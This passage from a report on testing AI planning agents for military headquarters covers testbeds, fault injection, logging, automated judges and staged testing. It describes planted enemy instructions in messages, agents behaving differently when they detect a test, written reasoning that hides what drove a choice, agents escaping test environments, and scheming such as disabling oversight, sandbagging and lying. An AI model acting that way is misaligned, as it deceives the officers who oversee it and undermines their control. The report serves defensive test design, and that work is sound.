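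Their main finding is that a programme can collect plenty of test results and state clear requirements, yet have no sound argument that fielded agents will behave as they did in the tests. They conclude that the public record does not support broad claims such as "the agent plans reliably". Narrower claims may be defensible once the methods for testing them mature. A programme might limit the agent to road moves by one brigade, judge every step as well as the final plan, and measure how much plans vary between runs. It could also use ordinary software to enforce some rules, such as rejecting any route over a bridge whose recorded weight limit is below a vehicle's weight. This check would not help if the recorded limit was wrong.

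Some evidence can only come from use, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a decision that officials must keep renewing. Where no test can settle a question, they recommend making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty and defining the conditions under which approval expires.

The researchers inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any agents. They read only public documents, so classified programmes or informal practice at test ranges may already fill some of the gaps. They chose interviewees through personal contacts. They did not assess how to restore human supervision, because that requires experiments with people. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints or other industries and are untried in military headquarters. The study is therefore a good guide to what testers should check, but not to how often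 agents fail.

### What the official rules cover

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. Language models are generative AI, so the manual does not cover the planning agent. Testers therefore cannot rely on the manual's AI procedures, such as the rule that developers must never receive the independent test data, although the exclusion does not prohibit fielding such an agent.

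The department has since published its two advisory 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing. The Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took effect in February 2026. It sets procedures for developmental cyber testing, so it does not replace the manual on operational testing of AI. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical AI programme through the department's main route for buying software, using the rules in force in November 2025. They found weak or absent direction on tracing models, deciding when to retrain them and managing declines in performance. Supplementary guidance covered some of this, but programme offices had to work out how to apply it themselves.

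The June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered the update of the autonomous weapons directive also called for standard test methods. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it put no office in charge of assurance and directed no funding to the work.

### A testbed for the planning agent

A suitable testbed would replicate the headquarters network, including its databases, maps and message system. People or scripted programs would play the rest of the staff, asking questions and revising their requests. A simulated adversary would move its forces and plant false reports. Because testers wrote the scenario, they would know which bridges are standing and which reports are false.

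They can then introduce faults at chosen steps and score the agent's response:

| Step | Scripted fault | What testers score |
|---|---|---|
| Search for bridges | An old report gives a higher weight limit than a new one | Whether the agent uses the new limit or points out the conflict |
| Look up fuel stocks | The database goes offline | Whether it waits, finds another source or invents a figure |
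| Read a message | The text contains instructions planted by the enemy | Whether it treats the text as information or obeys it |
| Combine the plans | The fuel agent has assumed a different road | Whether it notices the mismatch |
| Send the orders | The officer has not approved them | Whether it waits for approval |

Scoring each step helps engineers decide what to fix. Suppose 39 of 100 runs end in an unsound plan, and in 26 of those the first error was a misread bridge report. Better handling of bridge reports could raise the number of sound plans from 61 to at most 87, and to fewer if some of those 26 runs contained other errors. Final scores alone can also hide dangerous luck, as when an agent invents a fuel figure that happens to be close to the true one.

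A program can check whether each final plan meets firm requirements, such as enough fuel and no overloaded bridges. Officers can then rank the remaining plans without knowing whether a person, the agent or both together wrote them.

Language models can also grade an agent's steps, which is much cheaper, but Richard and colleagues report serious weaknesses in these judges. No judge did well on every type of task in the first benchmark with expert labels, and verdicts can change when testers reword the grading instructions without changing their meaning. Testers can use automated judges to find runs that deserve a closer look, as long as officers check a random sample of the remaining runs.

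The Pentagon wants to buy much of this equipment. Peck's *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that in March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a "harness" that could test any supplier's AI in the same way. The harness should reproduce degraded networks, run automated attacks on the AI, and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026) adds that the benchmarks must break each capability into measurable tasks, resist gaming and cover work classified up to top secret. These requirements come from a request for proposals, so they show what officials think testers still lack.

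### What an agent's log should contain

An agent needs the same kind of record as the drone's cognitive instrumentation provides, but the entries are different:

| Log entry | Example from the river crossing |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The officer's request and the developer's standing instructions |
| Model version | The supplier's exact version and settings at the time |
| Memory | Notes the agent kept from last week's planning |
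| Tool calls | Each database query, with the full reply and the time |
| Permissions | The agent could read fuel stocks and draft orders, but not send them |
| Human approvals | Who approved the orders, when, and what the screen showed |

Storage is rarely a problem. If each of the 50 steps produces 100 kilobytes of text, the whole log takes up 5 megabytes, less than a thirtieth of a second of the drone's uncompressed video. Testers can therefore keep everything, subject to secrecy rules.

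Testers replay a run by giving the agent recorded database replies instead of connecting it to live databases. If the agent sends a query it did not send the first time, the log contains no reply to it. Testers also need the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. Contracts can require suppliers to keep old versions available for testing, or to say when they change a model.

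Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and the log should include this text. It may reveal a mistake at once, for example if the agent writes that a bridge can carry 70 tonnes when the limit in the report is 40. But the reasoning is also model output, so it may leave out something that influenced the choice, or justify a choice the model would have made anyway.

Suppose the agent recommends the northern bridge and writes that the route is shorter. Its memory also contains a note that the commander likes the northern bridge, and with that note it picks the northern bridge in nearly all runs. Testers delete the note, change nothing else and run the task 20 times. If the agent now picks the southern bridge in 18 of those runs, the note influenced its choice even though its written reasoning never mentioned it.

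An agent's written reasoning can also mislead automated judges. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Testers should therefore score an agent's actions separately from its explanation of them.

### Recognised tests and leaking testbeds

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a test, for example because the scenario is too tidy or the replica network contains obviously invented names. An agent that always waits for approval before sending orders in the testbed might not always wait at headquarters. Good results are therefore weaker evidence than bad ones, since an unapproved order in a test shows that the agent can send one. More realistic scenarios help, and so does comparing the test logs with logs from supervised, low-risk work.

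Agents have also reached real systems from test environments meant to contain them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes. Richard and colleagues cite these failures as evidence that testing of the most advanced models remains largely ad hoc. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, relaying a DefenseScoop report, mentions incidents in which agents from leading AI laboratories escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations.

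Test teams should therefore gather evidence that the testbed is isolated. Before the first run, and after each change of model or tools, a separate team can check that no route leads from the testbed to a working network. The testbed should hold no real passwords, and the agent should have no access to the monitoring or shutdown controls. Agents that are meant to work separately also need to be isolated from each other. These precautions make the testbed less realistic because the agent works with copies of databases instead of live ones, so some faults will appear only in supervised use.

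A breach can also affect the results, because an agent that got out of the testbed or exchanged messages with other agents may have found information that testers meant to withhold. Testers should set aside the score for that run and review earlier runs in the same testbed.

### Alternating developmental and operational testing

In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) propose alternating between developmental and operational testing. Their memorandum draws on work at Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced models for *scheming*, where a model pursues goals its developers or users did not intend and hides this from them. Testers would look for behaviour such as disabling oversight, deliberately underperforming, gaining unauthorised access and lying. They would also attack the safeguards around the model to see whether those would contain it if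 it misbehaved.

Testing would begin in a controlled environment, and operational testing would follow in small steps, starting with unclassified information, few permissions and little potential for harm. If the model did something worrying, testers would send it back to developmental testing. For example, the planning agent might first work on an old exercise, then draft plans for real supply runs that an officer checks, and only later handle classified plans. If it tried to send an order without approval while planning supply runs, testers would recreate the situation in the testbed, look for the cause and repeat the tests before letting it continue.

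Agencies would write down the results they expect before testing. Pistillo and Stix also suggest putting these expectations into prototype contracts, so that a supplier would have to meet them to win a production contract. They concede that no evaluation can guarantee a model is reliable; their tests can only reveal reasons to distrust it.

One objection is that the Pentagon lacks the people to do this testing. Kane and Chaudhry argue that it has no office able to evaluate generative AI independently at the scale needed. They report that its operational test office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list since the 2025 staff cuts, and that its Responsible AI office has also lost staff.

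Alternating tests also take time. If a developmental round takes two weeks and an operational round takes four, two cycles take 12 weeks, but the department wants each new model in use within 30 days. Its January strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kane and Chaudhry reply that operators will bypass a model they don't trust, so rushed testing can slow adoption. A programme could meet both aims by using new models for low-risk work after a short standard test and keeping the older model on riskier tasks until the new one passes the longer tests.

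It is also uncertain how much the proposed tests would predict. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that researchers have observed scheming mainly in controlled settings, often after giving the model a conflicting goal, and that current models may pose no imminent danger of scheming. An agent that behaves well during supply runs may not do so when planning an attack. For the river crossing, a misread bridge report may be a more likely cause of failure than deception, so testing only for scheming would miss much of the risk.

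US Army Cyber Command is expanding its AI agents' work in stages. The agents first practised in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then began working on the Army's part of the department's network, according to The Vanguard USA. The commander said in October 2026 that none had strayed so far. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that people check the agents' work every day, retrain them when needed and decide which tasks still need a human check. To decide this well, the command needs to know how often each check still catches an error.
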